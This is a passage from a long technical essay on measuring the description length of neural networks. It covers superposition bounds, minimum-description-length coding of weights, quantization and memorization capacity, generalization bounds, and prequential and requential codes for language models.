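One explanation for the larger circuits in dense models is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the network detects, such as being inside a quotation. The network represents each feature as a pattern of activity across many neurons, and each neuron is part of many patterns.

Four neurons, for example, can represent six features if each feature activates a different pair. If only one feature is present, the active pair identifies it. If two are present, the code can fail, because the pairs (1, 2) and (3, 4) activate the same four neurons as the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 4). Superposition therefore relies on few features being present at once. With nearly independent patterns, the number of features a layer can store this way grows exponentially with its width.

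Storing features is easier than computing new ones from them. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) treats features as nodes of a circuit and says that a layer computes in superposition if it has fewer neurons than output features. If networks do this on a large scale, their number of neurons is a poor measure of the size of the circuit they implement.

### A limit from below

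Pruning and distillation can show only that a smaller network is sufficient. Adler and Shavit (2024) prove in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that some tasks require a network of at least a certain size. In their main example, a network receives m true-or-false features, at most two of them true at a time, and has to compute m′ new features, each the AND of two inputs. The architecture is fixed, so only the parameters can determine which pairs the network combines.

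The basic bound comes from counting functions. Each list of pairs defines a different function, which needs its own setting of the parameters. With 1,000 inputs there are 499,500 possible pairs, so there are about 499,500^1000 lists of 1,000 different pairs. For almost all of these lists, the parameters must contain at least the base-2 logarithm of that number, about 18,900 bits. The minimum grows in proportion to m′ log m′, whatever the architecture. Adler and Shavit extend the bound to networks that make mistakes on some inputs, provided that the functions differ on enough inputs to be told apart despite the mistakes.

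At 4 bits per weight, 18,900 bits require about 4,700 weights, or one square layer of 69 neurons. With a fixed number of square layers, the number of neurons must therefore grow at least as fast as the square root of m′ log m′. So n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n such features, far fewer than the exponential number they can store.

Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come within logarithmic factors of these limits. When each input takes part in few ANDs, they assign each output a random set of neurons. Each of the output's two inputs, when true, adds 1 to every neuron in the set. Each neuron then subtracts 1 and replaces negative results with zero, so the set is active only if both inputs are true. The sets overlap, which causes weak false signals. Further steps average these out and remove what remains. Adler and Shavit report that later work found the same technique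 in small networks after ordinary training.

The bound applies to bits rather than to the number of wires. An ordinary network without superposition could compute the 1,000 ANDs with 1,000 neurons, each with two incoming wires of weight 1. It has only 2,000 nonzero weights, fewer than the 4,700 above, because the positions of those weights hold all the information. Specifying each pair of inputs takes log₂ 499,500, or 18.9 bits, so the entire wiring list takes about 18,900 bits, which is the minimum. Superposition can reduce the number of neurons in this example, but it can't shorten the description.

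Like other counting arguments, this one applies to almost all lists of pairs, not to any particular one. A network that combines each input with its neighbor, for example, has a much shorter description. The order of the outputs accounts for about 8,500 of the 18,900 bits, and Adler and Shavit's bounds are weaker if order doesn't matter. They also list as a limitation that they consider only true-or-false features, few of them active. They conclude that the number of parameters is a good estimate of how many features a network computes, but the proof gives a maximum for tasks of this type, and a trained network may compute far fewer.

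Later work suggests that the limits on width depend more on the exact task than they had seemed to. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compares Adler and Shavit's construction, in which a network of width d imitates circuits of width nearly d², with one by Hänni and colleagues, in which the circuits have width about d^1.5. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the difference between exact and approximate outputs does not by itself explain why published bounds disagree. The widths also depend on how the inputs are encoded, how many features are active and whether the layers have to work in sequence.

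The definition of success matters too. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) shows that a layer can fail on most inputs even when its error rate, averaged over its gates, is below 10^(-21). It adds that having far fewer neurons than features does not prove that a network computes in superposition, since several mechanisms could produce that ratio.

Small trained networks provide some direct evidence. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) describes networks that learned to compute 100 features about equally well with fewer than 100 neurons. Their training penalized the fourth power of each error, so neglecting any one feature would have greatly increased the loss. The best solution that did not share neurons between features had about 26 times as much error as these networks. Nobody has a complete list of the features that any large language model computes,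 so Adler and Shavit's bound can't yet provide a minimum size for one.

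## Bits needed to store the trained weights

Adler and Shavit's minimum is in bits, so we can convert it to a number of weights only if we know how many bits each weight holds. If weights lie between −1 and 1, stating that a weight is 0.7312 takes about 14 bits, while stating that it lies anywhere between 0.5 and 1 takes two. Each weight adds one to a count of nonzero weights, even though the first takes about seven times as many bits to describe.

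### Sending a network in two parts

Hinton and van Camp (1993), in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, imagine a sender who has a set of inputs with the correct outputs, and a receiver who has only the inputs. Both know the network's architecture in advance. The sender trains a network, sends its weights, and then sends a correction for each example, so that the receiver can reconstruct every correct output. The length of this two-part code is

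|H| + |D:H|,

where |H| is the number of bits for the weights and |D:H| is the number of bits for the data once the receiver has the network. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that, with a suitable code, |D:H| equals the usual training loss summed over the data. Ordinary training therefore shortens the second part of the message and ignores the first.

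Suppose a network with 1,000 weights predicts 10,000 yes-or-no answers, which would take 10,000 bits to send without a network. Sending them with the network takes the weights plus corrections to its predictions. At 8 bits per weight, the weights take 8,000 bits, and if the corrections take half a bit per answer, the total is 13,000 bits, which is worse than using no network. At 3 bits per weight, the predictions are a little worse and the corrections might take 0.6 bits per answer, but the total falls to 9,000. At 1 bit per weight, the corrections might take 0.95 bits per answer, and the total rises to 10,500. The best precision is the one at which another bit per weight would add more bits to the weights than it would remove from the corrections.

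If every weight is stored with the same fine precision and comes from a bell-shaped distribution, the number of bits it needs grows with its square. Minimizing the bits then amounts to weight decay, a common training penalty on squared weights. Hinton and van Camp call storing every weight this precisely a terrible waste of bits, because many weights don't need such precision. Weight decay can also undercount the information in a very small weight, which can hold a lot in its later digits.

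Their solution is to make the weights noisy during training. Sender and receiver agree on a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation s for each weight. Training then settles on a mean μ and a noise level σ, and the weight costs

log₂(s/σ) + (σ² + μ² − s²) / (2s² ln 2) bits.

With s = 1 and μ = 0.5, a weight that tolerates noise of 0.01 takes 6.1 bits to store, and one that tolerates noise of 0.5 takes 0.64 bits. A weight that works equally well anywhere under the agreed curve takes no bits.

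A noisy weight counts for few bits, even though the sender must transmit an exact value. Hinton and van Camp explain this with the "bits back" argument. The sender uses random bits to pick the exact value. After decoding the message, the receiver has all the training data, so it can rerun the training and work out which random bits the sender used. Those bits could have carried a different message, so they aren't counted in the network's size in bits.

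Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1994), in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, express the same idea geometrically. They draw the largest box around a trained network's weights within which the error stays acceptably low. A weight that can move by Δ within the box contributes −log₂ Δ bits, so doubling every Δ saves one bit per weight. They trained networks to find large boxes, which are flat minima, and tested them on a noisy classification task with 200 training examples. In ten trials, error on new data was at most 0.25 percentage points above the lowest possible rate, compared with 1.1 to 1.4 points for standard training. The method had effectively switched off all but one of the hidden units.

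The size of the box does not give the complete description length, however. In a network whose units replace negative sums with zero, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the function unchanged. For a unit with three incoming weights and one outgoing weight, this makes the box 100 times larger and seems to save 6.6 bits. But the incoming weights also cover a wider range, and the number of bits depends on the precision relative to the range of values that the receiver expects.

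### How fast the good region shrinks

In many networks, the weights that work well form a shape other than a box. For example, if a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, only the product ab matters, so the good settings lie along a curve. Urdshals and colleagues extend the two-part code to such cases using singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which different weights can give the same function.

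V(ε) is the volume of all weight settings whose loss is within ε of the best. Specifying this region takes about log₂(W/V(ε)) bits, where W is the volume of all allowed settings. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient, so each halving of ε adds about λ bits.

The table uses three losses for a network with two weights between −1 and 1 to show what λ measures. For each loss, it gives the number of bits needed to specify the good region.

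| Loss | λ | ε = 1/256 | ε = 1/65,536 | ε = 1/16,777,216 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 8.3 | 16.3 | 24.3 |
| w₁² | 1/2 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| w₁² × w₂⁴ | 1/4 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

The tolerance halves eight times from one column to the next, so the number of bits needed rises by about 8λ. With w₁² + w₂², both weights matter and the good region is a small disc. With w₁², w₂ can take any value and the region is a strip. With w₁² × w₂⁴, the region is a cross that stays wide even at small tolerances.

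A model is regular if different weights always give different functions and every direction in weight space affects the loss. A regular model with d weights has a small ellipsoid as its good region, and its λ is d/2. In a neural network, redundancy makes λ smaller, and λ can differ between solutions within the same architecture.

V(ε)/W is the chance that weights drawn uniformly from the allowed region compute nearly the desired function, which also links this code to the prior that Mingard and colleagues estimated. The length of the first part of the message is therefore minus the logarithm of a prior probability, as in Solomonoff's scheme, but with an architecture in place of a universal computer.

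The best tolerance depends on the number of data points, n. A tolerance of ε adds up to about ε bits to each correction, or nε in total, while the weights cost about λ log₂(1/ε). With a million data points and λ = 1, a tolerance of 1/1,000 costs about 1,000 + 10 bits, a tolerance of one in a million costs 1 + 20, and a tolerance of one in a billion costs almost nothing for the corrections but 30 bits for the weights. The best choice is near 1/n. Urdshals and colleagues prove that a two-part code exists whose length exceeds the ideal by

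λ log n,

apart from smaller terms. The ideal is the length for a sender and receiver who already know the true distribution of the data. The proof assumes that the data points are independent and that some setting of the weights matches this distribution exactly.

The preference for a low λ weakens as data accumulate, because the bits added by a higher loss grow in proportion to n, while those added by complexity grow only with its logarithm. Suppose one solution has a λ lower by 100 but a loss higher by 0.01 bits per data point. It gives the shorter message up to about 174,000 data points, after which the more complex solution does. If two solutions have the same loss, no amount of data reverses the preference for the lower λ.

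Urdshals and colleagues also estimate how finely one must round each weight. A grid with spacing h divides the weight space into cells of volume h^d. If a cell may be as large as V(ε), each weight needs about

(λ/d) × log₂(1/ε) bits.

They present this step as less formal than the theorem, and the strip shows why. At ε = 1/256, the formula gives 2 bits per weight, or 4 in total. But a square cell with the same area as the strip would stick out on both sides. To keep the cell inside the strip, the grid needs 4 bits per weight, or 8 in total, because it uses as many bits for the free weight as for the one that matters. Evenly spaced rounding can therefore need more bits than the best two-part code.

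### Rounding the Pythia models

Urdshals and colleagues tested this relationship on models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models with saved copies from throughout training. They rounded every weight to one of a set of evenly spaced values and looked for the smallest set that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. They chose this tolerance because the loss began to climb steeply at about that point, and other tolerances gave similar curves. The tolerance is generous, since a rise of 0.5 increases perplexity by 65% if the loss is in natural-log units, as is usual.

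The estimate of λ came from letting the weights drift randomly around their trained values and measuring how much the average loss increased. As the models trained, the estimated λ rose and their weights had to be rounded more finely. Over long stretches of training, a straight line relating the two accounted for about 98% of the variation (R² ≈ 0.98).

The fit is weaker evidence for the formula than this number suggests. The formula predicts that the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of rounding values, rises linearly with λ, but the fits use the number of values itself. Over a narrow range, the two relationships are hard to tell apart. λ and the number of rounding values also both rise steadily during training, and plotting the number of rounding values against the training step gives similar curves, so the correlation may partly reflect training time. Other forms of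 compression gave less regular results. When Urdshals and colleagues replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, compressibility mostly followed λ, but it levelled off late in training for the largest model. Removing random attention heads gave curves too ragged to compare.

The estimates of λ also can't be correct in absolute terms. They are in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters, whereas a regular model with a billion parameters would have a λ of 500 million. With λ = 500 and a tolerance of 0.5, the whole network would fit into about 500 bits according to the formula. A tolerance a million times smaller would add only 10,000 more. Urdshals and colleagues list unrealistic values among the method's problems, along with gaps in the theory of the sampling procedure and sensitivity to its settings. They therefore compare only stages of the same model,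 with the same settings throughout.

### Fewer bits per weight and more weights

Engineers usually round more cleverly than this. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) describes methods that choose the rounding of each weight to limit the change in the network's outputs. It then compresses the rounded weights with an ordinary lossless compressor and uses the compressed file's length as the model's description length. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) report in *Requential Coding* that the best methods for rounding trained language models reach 4 bits per weight or fewer with little loss in performance.

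Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Precision* that rounding a network's weights after training does more damage if the network was trained on more data, and that additional data eventually make the rounded network worse. This agrees with the Pythia results. A fixed number of bits per weight therefore can't give the description length of every network of a given size.

Training with rounded weights from the start allows fewer bits. Kumar and colleagues treat lower precision as a reduction in the effective number of parameters, as Frantar and colleagues do with their multipliers. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) fits a similar law to models with 0.8 to 3.9 billion parameters. In that law, each additional bit of precision adds less effective capacity than the one before. The paper's bit count includes the scale factors stored with each block of weights. For example, a 16-bit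 factor for every 128 weights adds an eighth of a bit per weight.

Frantar and colleagues' multipliers also show which weight precision reaches a given loss with the fewest bits. A 1-bit weight counted as 0.466 of a normal 16-bit weight, so a 1-bit network needs 1/0.466, or 2.15, times as many weights to reach the same loss after training on the same data. The table leaves out scale factors.

| Bits per weight | Weights for equal loss | Total bits for equal loss |
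|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 4 | 1.08 | 27% |
| 2 | 1.42 | 18% |
| 1 | 2.15 | 13% |

If these fits hold at the sizes in question, the largest network takes the fewest bits to describe but performs the most multiplications. A preference for few operations would favor the 16-bit network instead.

### How much information weights hold

The size of a network's file doesn't measure how much information the network has learned. One way to measure that is to train it on invented biographies, as Zhu and colleagues did with looped models. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) gave each invented person a random birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. These facts and the person's pronoun come to about 48 bits, not counting the name. They then calculated the minimum number of bits a model must store to recall the facts as accurately as it did.

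The answer was again about 2 bits per parameter, across many sizes and shapes of network. A model with 100 million parameters can hold the details of about four million such people. To reach this level, training must repeat each fact about 1,000 times; after 100 exposures, the models held only about 1 bit per parameter. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits left the capacity unchanged, but rounding to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. Mixture-of-experts models with 32 experts held only 1.3 times less than dense ones, although they used just 8.8% of their parameters at a time.

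Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, instead used random strings, which have no pattern to learn. A string of 64 tokens, each chosen from 2,048 equally likely ones, contains 704 bits. If a trained network's predictions would compress the string to 300 bits, the network must hold 404 bits of information about it. They added this up over all strings and increased the number of strings until the total stopped growing, which gave a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter.

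Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the networks' average capacity only slightly, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. On ordinary text, models memorized individual passages until they reached capacity, then began to learn general patterns instead. Double descent began at the same point, when the information in the data exceeded the network's capacity in bits.

Li gives the two estimates as a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter, but other networks can fall outside it. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the test of Morris and colleagues on a different family of small transformers and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. It adds that each measured maximum is an amount some network stored, so the true capacity may be higher. Ordinary training data also lower the amount of useful information stored. When seven eighths of the training tokens were worthless, Allen-Zhu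 and Li's models held 20 times fewer useful facts after 100 exposures to each.

These measurements give a minimum description length for the networks tested. A description of a network that used fewer bits than the network holds about random data would compress that data below its information content, which is almost always impossible. A network with a million parameters that has memorized 3.5 million random bits therefore has no description much shorter than 3.5 million bits. This minimum doesn't carry over to a network trained on ordinary text, which may hold much less information than its capacity allows. Qiu and colleagues describe language models in about 1 bit per parameter, using a code that never sends the weights. That is less than the capacity found in either experiment, but it doesn't contradict those results.

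### File sizes that guarantee performance

Researchers also use description lengths to prove how well a network will do on new data. The proof relies on there being few short files. Suppose that a network's true error rate is higher than its error on n random training examples by a gap g. The probability of such a lucky result is at most e^(−2ng²) for any one network chosen in advance. There are at most 2^L networks with a description of L bits, so the chance that any of them is this lucky is at most 2^L times as large. Setting this chance to a small number δ and solving for the gap gives

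g = √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

With a million examples, a description of 10,000 bits and δ = 1%, the true error rate is at most 5.9 percentage points above the training error. If the description takes a million bits, the bound rises to 59 points, which is vacuous for a yes-or-no question because guessing gives an error rate of 50%. A more general version allows descriptions of different lengths and gives each network a prior weight of 2^(−L). *Bound to Disagree* (2026) reports that researchers introduced Solomonoff's universal prior into these bounds in 2022, using the length of a compressed network in place of its Kolmogorov complexity.

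*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first useful bounds of this kind for language models, including models with more than 800 million parameters. It kept the description short by restricting how training could change the initial random weights. This restriction made the models worse, and *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) points out that the ones with useful bounds wrote ungrammatical text. The 2023 bounds also treated each document as one data point, which made n, the number of data points, small. The 2024 paper treats each token as a data point instead and extends the bounds to models with 70 billion parameters.

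For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a common recipe for making the best use of a compute budget, Qiu and colleagues use a bound that adds at least

C ln V + √(2C)

to the training loss per token. Here V is the size of the vocabulary and C is approximately the description length divided by the number of training tokens, in natural-log units. With 4 bits per parameter, C is 0.14. For a vocabulary of 50,000, the loss on new text could then exceed the training loss by 2.0 or more, whereas guessing at random gives a loss of 10.8. At 1 bit per parameter, the minimum allowance falls to 0.64. Finzi and colleagues set the previous record in 2025 by rounding weights to 4 bits. Qiu and colleagues beat even an idealized version of that method, in which rounding does no harm, with their shorter code.

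A certified size is an upper bound on a network's description length, obtained from an actual code for that network. The bound holds whether the bits record general rules, memorized facts or nothing useful. The estimates of 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter measure how much information networks held when they had stored as much as they could. 4-bit weights therefore don't show that a network has learned 4 bits per parameter, and it would be a mistake to use 3.6 bits per parameter in a proof about a network trained on ordinary text.

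### The same bits at different speeds, and shorter descriptions

All these lengths are relative to an architecture that the receiver already has, and they are a poor guide to the network's running time. A network with 70 billion 1-bit weights takes up as much space as one with 7 billion 10-bit weights, but if both are dense, the first performs ten times as many multiplications per token. Rounding a network's weights leaves the number of multiplications unchanged, but each one takes fewer gates, so the equivalent circuit is smaller. The layers still have to run in the same order. On real hardware, rounded networks can be faster mainly because the computer has less data to read from memory.

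A file of weights may also be far from the shortest program for the network. *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* (2024) describes networks in a language with a command for repeating a sequence of symbols. If a network carries out a program of length L with v variables, its description needs at most a constant times

L³ v² log₂ B

symbols, where B limits the size of the numbers that the program handles. A list of the network's weights may be much longer, because the network, like an unrolled circuit, contains a separate copy of the machinery for each repetition. The theorem covers networks built by hand from a program, though, and nobody knows how to find such a program for a typical trained network.

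Sometimes there is an obvious program shorter than the file of weights. Qiu and colleagues consider a network with billions of parameters trained on only a few data points. Its weights look random, and there is a limit to how much rounding can shrink them. A billion weights at 4 bits each take up 4 gigabits. But if the training data are ten pages of text, they take about 240,000 bits, and the training program and the seed for the initial random weights might take a million more. A receiver with these could run the training and recover every weight exactly, from a message thousands of times shorter than the file. The receiver would have to repeat all the computation of training, but Levin's measure adds only about 66 bits for even 10^20 steps.

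## Bits measured from the course of training

A receiver who can rerun the training needs only the training data, not the weights. The data may take up more space than the weights, but the partly trained network can help compress it.

### Sending labels instead of weights

Suppose a sender and a receiver have the same set of photographs, but only the sender has the labels. They agree in advance on an architecture, the initial random weights and the training procedure, including the order of the examples. The sender encodes the first label using the untrained network's predictions. This takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct label. Both sides then train their copies of the network on that example, so the copies remain identical. The sender encodes the second label with the updated network, and so on. At the end, the receiver has all the labels and the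 trained network, although the sender never transmitted any weights.

The length of a prequential code is the sum of the network's losses on each label, measured just before the network trains on that label. This sum is the area under the loss curve.

Suppose encoding 10,000 yes-or-no labels this way takes 6,000 bits, and the final network would need only 0.2 bits per label. The table shows one way this could happen.

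| Labels | Bits per label | Bits sent | Bits above 0.2 per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 1.00 | 1,000 | 800 |
| 1,001 to 3,000 | 0.90 | 1,800 | 1,400 |
| 3,001 to 6,000 | 0.60 | 1,800 | 1,200 |
| 6,001 to 10,000 | 0.35 | 1,400 | 600 |
| All | 0.60 | 6,000 | 4,000 |

If the receiver had held the final network from the start, sending the labels would have taken 2,000 bits. The other 4,000 bits were needed because the receiver did not have it, and researchers use them as an estimate of the network's description length. On a graph, they are the area between the loss curve and the final loss. A network that learns its task from few examples therefore gets a low estimate, however many weights it has.

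The message determines both the labels and the network, so its length is an upper bound on their joint description length. Subtracting the bits needed to encode the labels given the network should leave the bits for the network. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024) adds the condition that the prequential code must compress the two together well.

Finzi and colleagues give two reasons why the subtraction is not rigorous. First, the 6,000 and the 2,000 are both upper bounds, and the difference between two upper bounds is not a bound. Suppose the shortest joint description took 5,500 bits, and the labels took only 500 given the network because they follow a pattern the network did not learn. The network would then need 5,000 bits instead of 4,000. Second, even if a 4,000-bit program for the network exists, it may take far longer to run than the training did. A receiver could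 decode the 6,000-bit message, but nobody has a 4,000-bit message that produces the network.

### The first measurements on deep networks

The prequential approach to statistics dates from 1984. Blier and Ollivier (2018) applied it to deep networks in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*. Retraining after every label would have been too slow, so they sent the labels in blocks and encoded each block with a network trained on all the earlier blocks. They used two standard sets of images in ten classes, MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (50,000 small photographs). The table gives the message length in thousands of bits.

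| Code | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels without any network | 199 | 166 |
| Weights at 32 bits each | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
| Pruned and rounded weights | over 400 | over 14,000 |
| Noisy weights | 22.2 | 89.0 |
| Prequential code | 4.1 | 45.3 |

The figures for stored weights leave out the corrections to the labels, so the complete messages would be longer. The networks also differ from row to row. Even so, the prequential message for CIFAR-10, which includes all the labels, is more than 9,000 times shorter than the file of 32-bit weights. The labels take only 166,000 bits to send without the network, so the network would seem to compress nothing if it were judged by the length of that file.

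Hinton and van Camp proposed the code with noisy weights. Training with it directly minimizes the message's length, so Blier and Ollivier were surprised that it did so much worse than the prequential code, which the network was not trained to shorten. It also favored small networks that classified new photographs poorly, whereas the network behind the best prequential code for CIFAR-10 classified 93.3% of them correctly.

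### Subtracting the training loss or the test loss

If a network predicts its training labels better than new ones, it has two final losses, and the estimate depends on which one is subtracted. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, use the loss on the training labels and call the result the prequential regret. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, use the loss on new examples from the same source. With n training labels, the definitions are

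regret = prequential length − n × final training loss,

excess description length = prequential length − n × final test loss.

In the example above, both are 4,000 bits if the final network needs 0.2 bits for old and new labels alike.

Regret and excess description length differ when a network memorizes random labels. Suppose each of 10,000 images has a label chosen at random from ten classes. No network can predict such a label before seeing it, so each label takes at least 3.32 bits on average to encode, and the whole message takes about 33,200. After many passes through the data, a large network can memorize all the labels, which brings its training loss close to zero, so the regret is about 33,200 bits. On new images it can only guess, at 3.32 bits per label, so the excess description length is about zero.

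In practice the excess description length could be negative. A network that has memorized random labels may also make confident predictions on new images, and it will be wrong nine times out of ten. Encoding the labels with such predictions takes more bits than giving every label equal probability. Donoway and colleagues prove that the measure is not negative on average, but only when no training step is expected to worsen predictions on new data. Training far past the point of overfitting breaks that condition.

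The regret is the better guide here to the length of a program that reproduces the network, since a network that has memorized 33,200 random bits almost certainly has no description much shorter than that. The excess description length measures what the network has learned about the source of the data, so it leaves out these bits, which are useless for predicting anything new. A simplicity prior in the strict sense would count the memorized labels too, since they are part of the program.

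A network may never memorize random labels if its training penalizes every bit of information in the weights. When Blier and Ollivier trained a network with noisy weights on randomly labeled digits, the trained weights held no information, and the message encoding the labels was as long as it would have been without a network. With the true labels, the weights accounted for half of the message.

### What the regret bounds, and how well it predicts

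Yang and colleagues tried to show that the regret is a bound and not only an estimate. They consider how probable each set of weights is as the result of running a training procedure on the same inputs with different labels. A code matched to these probabilities gives likelier weights shorter descriptions. They prove that the expected regret is at least the expected length of the trained weights in this code, minus any random bits that the receiver can recover afterwards, as in Hinton and van Camp's scheme.

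The theorem assumes that the trained network gives the training labels at least as high a probability as someone could give them knowing only the inputs, the procedure and the final weights. Yang and colleagues point out that this assumption can fail if the network fits its data badly, or if it memorizes so strongly that the weights nearly identify the labels. Nobody can check the assumption directly for a realistic network. Nobody can write down the code in practice either, because that would require knowing how likely training is to end at each setting of the weights.

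They therefore tested a consequence by training 540 networks on CIFAR-10 and 99 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, with varying depth, batch size, weight decay and other settings. They compared each network's regret with its generalization gap, the difference between its performance on new and on training images. On CIFAR-10 the correlation was 0.92, whether they measured the gap in loss or in classification errors. An earlier estimate of how much information the weights hold about the training data had a correlation with the gap of only 0.25 for loss and 0.08 for errors. On CIFAR-100, the correlations with the regret also exceeded 0.9. Three of those networks, all of which had failed to learn even their training data, had a negative regret, which can't be an upper bound on any length.

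These correlations are less impressive than they look, because the regret already contains the gap. Subtracting one definition above from the other gives

regret = excess description length + n × (test loss − training loss).

The last term is the generalization gap in loss multiplied by the number of labels. A quantity usually correlates with one of its parts, even if the rest is unrelated to that part. The gap in classification errors tends to rise and fall with the gap in loss, though it is not itself part of the regret. The prequential length would be a fairer test because it contains neither of the final losses.

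When a language model trains on each text only once, its final losses on that text and on new text are close, so the choice between the two definitions should matter little.

### Predicting which feature a network will use

If training favors short descriptions, description lengths should predict which of several workable rules a network learns. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. They started from the two-part code, which adds the bits needed to describe a rule to the bits needed to encode the labels given that rule. A short but inaccurate rule gives the smallest total when data are scarce, and a longer, more accurate one does so as data accumulate. If one rule takes 500 bits and leaves 0.5 bits per label, and another takes 3,000 bits and leaves 0.25, the second gives the smaller total above 10,000 examples.

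The task was to tell whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than five. Each image contained three clues. The digit's shape determined the answer, apart from some noise. The digit's color was also linked to the answer, but the link varied between several simulated environments. A watermark in the last column of pixels showed which environment the image came from, but a network could use it only by memorizing an arbitrary set of patterns.

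Marty and colleagues estimated the description length of the rule for each clue by shuffling the other clues to make them useless, training a network on the result and measuring the area between the loss curve and the final loss. From this they calculated the number of examples at which the clue that gives the shortest total description should change. They then trained fresh networks on the intact images, with training sets of many sizes, and shuffled one clue at a time in the test images. The network relied on the clue whose shuffling harmed its performance most.

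As the training set grew, networks switched from using color to using shape and, in a second set of experiments, from using shape to using watermarks. Adding more watermark patterns, which lengthens the description of the rule, delayed the switch to watermarks. Weakening the link between color and answer made the switch from color to shape happen earlier. Across all the variations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

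The networks shifted gradually from one clue to the next, whereas the theory predicts an outright switch. Marty and colleagues attribute the gradual shift to mixed rules that use some of both clues. Their calculation leaves these rules out. They also list as a limitation that their clues are cleanly separated, because the features of real data overlap and interact.

The result is good evidence that prequential length predicts what a network will learn, at least on one artificial task. But the experiment measured each rule's length by how quickly a network learned it, then used the same kind of network to test which rule would be learned. A "simple" rule here is one that such a network learns from few examples. Ranking the rules by the length of their Python programs could give a different order. Running time did not affect the result, because every candidate rule ran in the same architecture.

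The second switch also shows that a longer description isn't always better. With enough data, the networks switched from using shape, which carries over to new environments, to using watermarks, which don't. Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting the amount of training data can sometimes keep a network using the more reliable rule.

### Prequential length and stored size in language models

Blier and Ollivier's receiver already had the images, so only the labels had to be sent. A language model has to predict the text itself, and most of the information in a text is unpredictable. A prequential code has to encode all of this information, even after the model has stopped learning from it. At 2 bits per token, 2 billion tokens take 4 gigabits, while sending the weights of a network with 100 million weights would take only 3.2 gigabits at 32 bits per weight.

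The requential code of Qiu and colleagues, which gave the figure of about 1 bit per parameter in the previous section, avoids this overhead by letting the training text vary. The network being described, called the student, generates candidate texts from random numbers that the sender and receiver share. The sender also has a teacher, usually a network of the same design that is training on real data. At each step, the sender uses the teacher to choose one candidate, by a rule that makes the chosen texts follow the teacher's distribution, and sends only that candidate's number. The receiver has the same student and random numbers, so it can regenerate the chosen text and train the student on it without access to the teacher.

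Sending the candidate's index takes about as many bits as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between teacher and student. The divergence is the average number of extra bits needed to encode the teacher's text with the student's predictions instead of the teacher's own. The message is therefore longer when the student has more left to learn from the teacher. If the two make the same predictions, any candidate will do and the message needs almost no bits, however unpredictable the text is.

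Qiu and colleagues compared these lengths with stored size. They trained networks of about 100 million parameters on 2 billion tokens from each of three sources: web text split into characters, web text split into ordinary tokens, and small grayscale images split into pixels. For all three, the prequential code was longer than the file of 32-bit weights, so it was useless as a description of the network. The requential code was shorter than a file with 4 bits per weight, and much shorter for the characters and the images. The area between the loss curve and the final loss was larger than the length of the requential code. Finzi and colleagues also found that it was typically several times larger, although the two measures usually ranked similar kinds of data in the same order.

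Qiu and colleagues found that larger networks had shorter descriptions at a fixed level of performance. They took the final loss of their smallest network as the target and measured how many bits each larger one needed to reach it. The number fell as the parameter count rose by two orders of magnitude. It also fell when they averaged the predictions of up to eight networks with 77 million parameters each, which multiplies the number of weights by up to eight. On this evidence, parameter count can be worse than a loose bound on description length, because description length can fall as parameter count rises.

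Larger networks compress further partly because they use more computation. They learn more from each token, so the sender has to supply less, but the receiver has to do more work for every token. Qiu and colleagues concede this and suggest that small networks might also compress further if the receiver used more computation on them.

The requential code is still only an upper bound. It describes the student, which only approximates a network trained in the ordinary way. The code never gets shorter during training, so it still includes anything the network has since forgotten.

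### Short codes that take a training run to read

Decoding a prequential or requential message requires repeating the training run, so a short message can be a very slow program. The table compares two descriptions of a language model with a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens. It assumes the usual number of FLOPs per parameter and counts each FLOP as one step.

| | Weights at 4 bits each | Requential code |
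|---|---|---|
| Length in bits | 4 billion | about 1 billion |
| Steps to the first prediction | 2 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 |
| Length plus log of steps | 4 billion | about 1 billion |
| Length plus steps | 6 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 |

The requential code scores better on Levin's measure, but if each step counts as much as a bit, the stored weights score better by a factor of 20 billion. A receiver who keeps the decoded weights has to repeat the training only once, but must then store the weights, which take more bits than the code.

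A small prequential length therefore does not indicate how fast the trained network runs. Slow decoding does not imply a slow network either, because the forward pass takes the same time whichever message the weights were decoded from.

Encoding is slower still, because the sender has to search for a suitable candidate among a number of texts that grows exponentially with the number of bits in the message. Qiu and colleagues calculated the message lengths without this search by drawing the texts directly from the teacher, which took 2.33 times as much computation as ordinary training. This is enough for a description length, which depends on how short the program is and not on whether anyone can find it.

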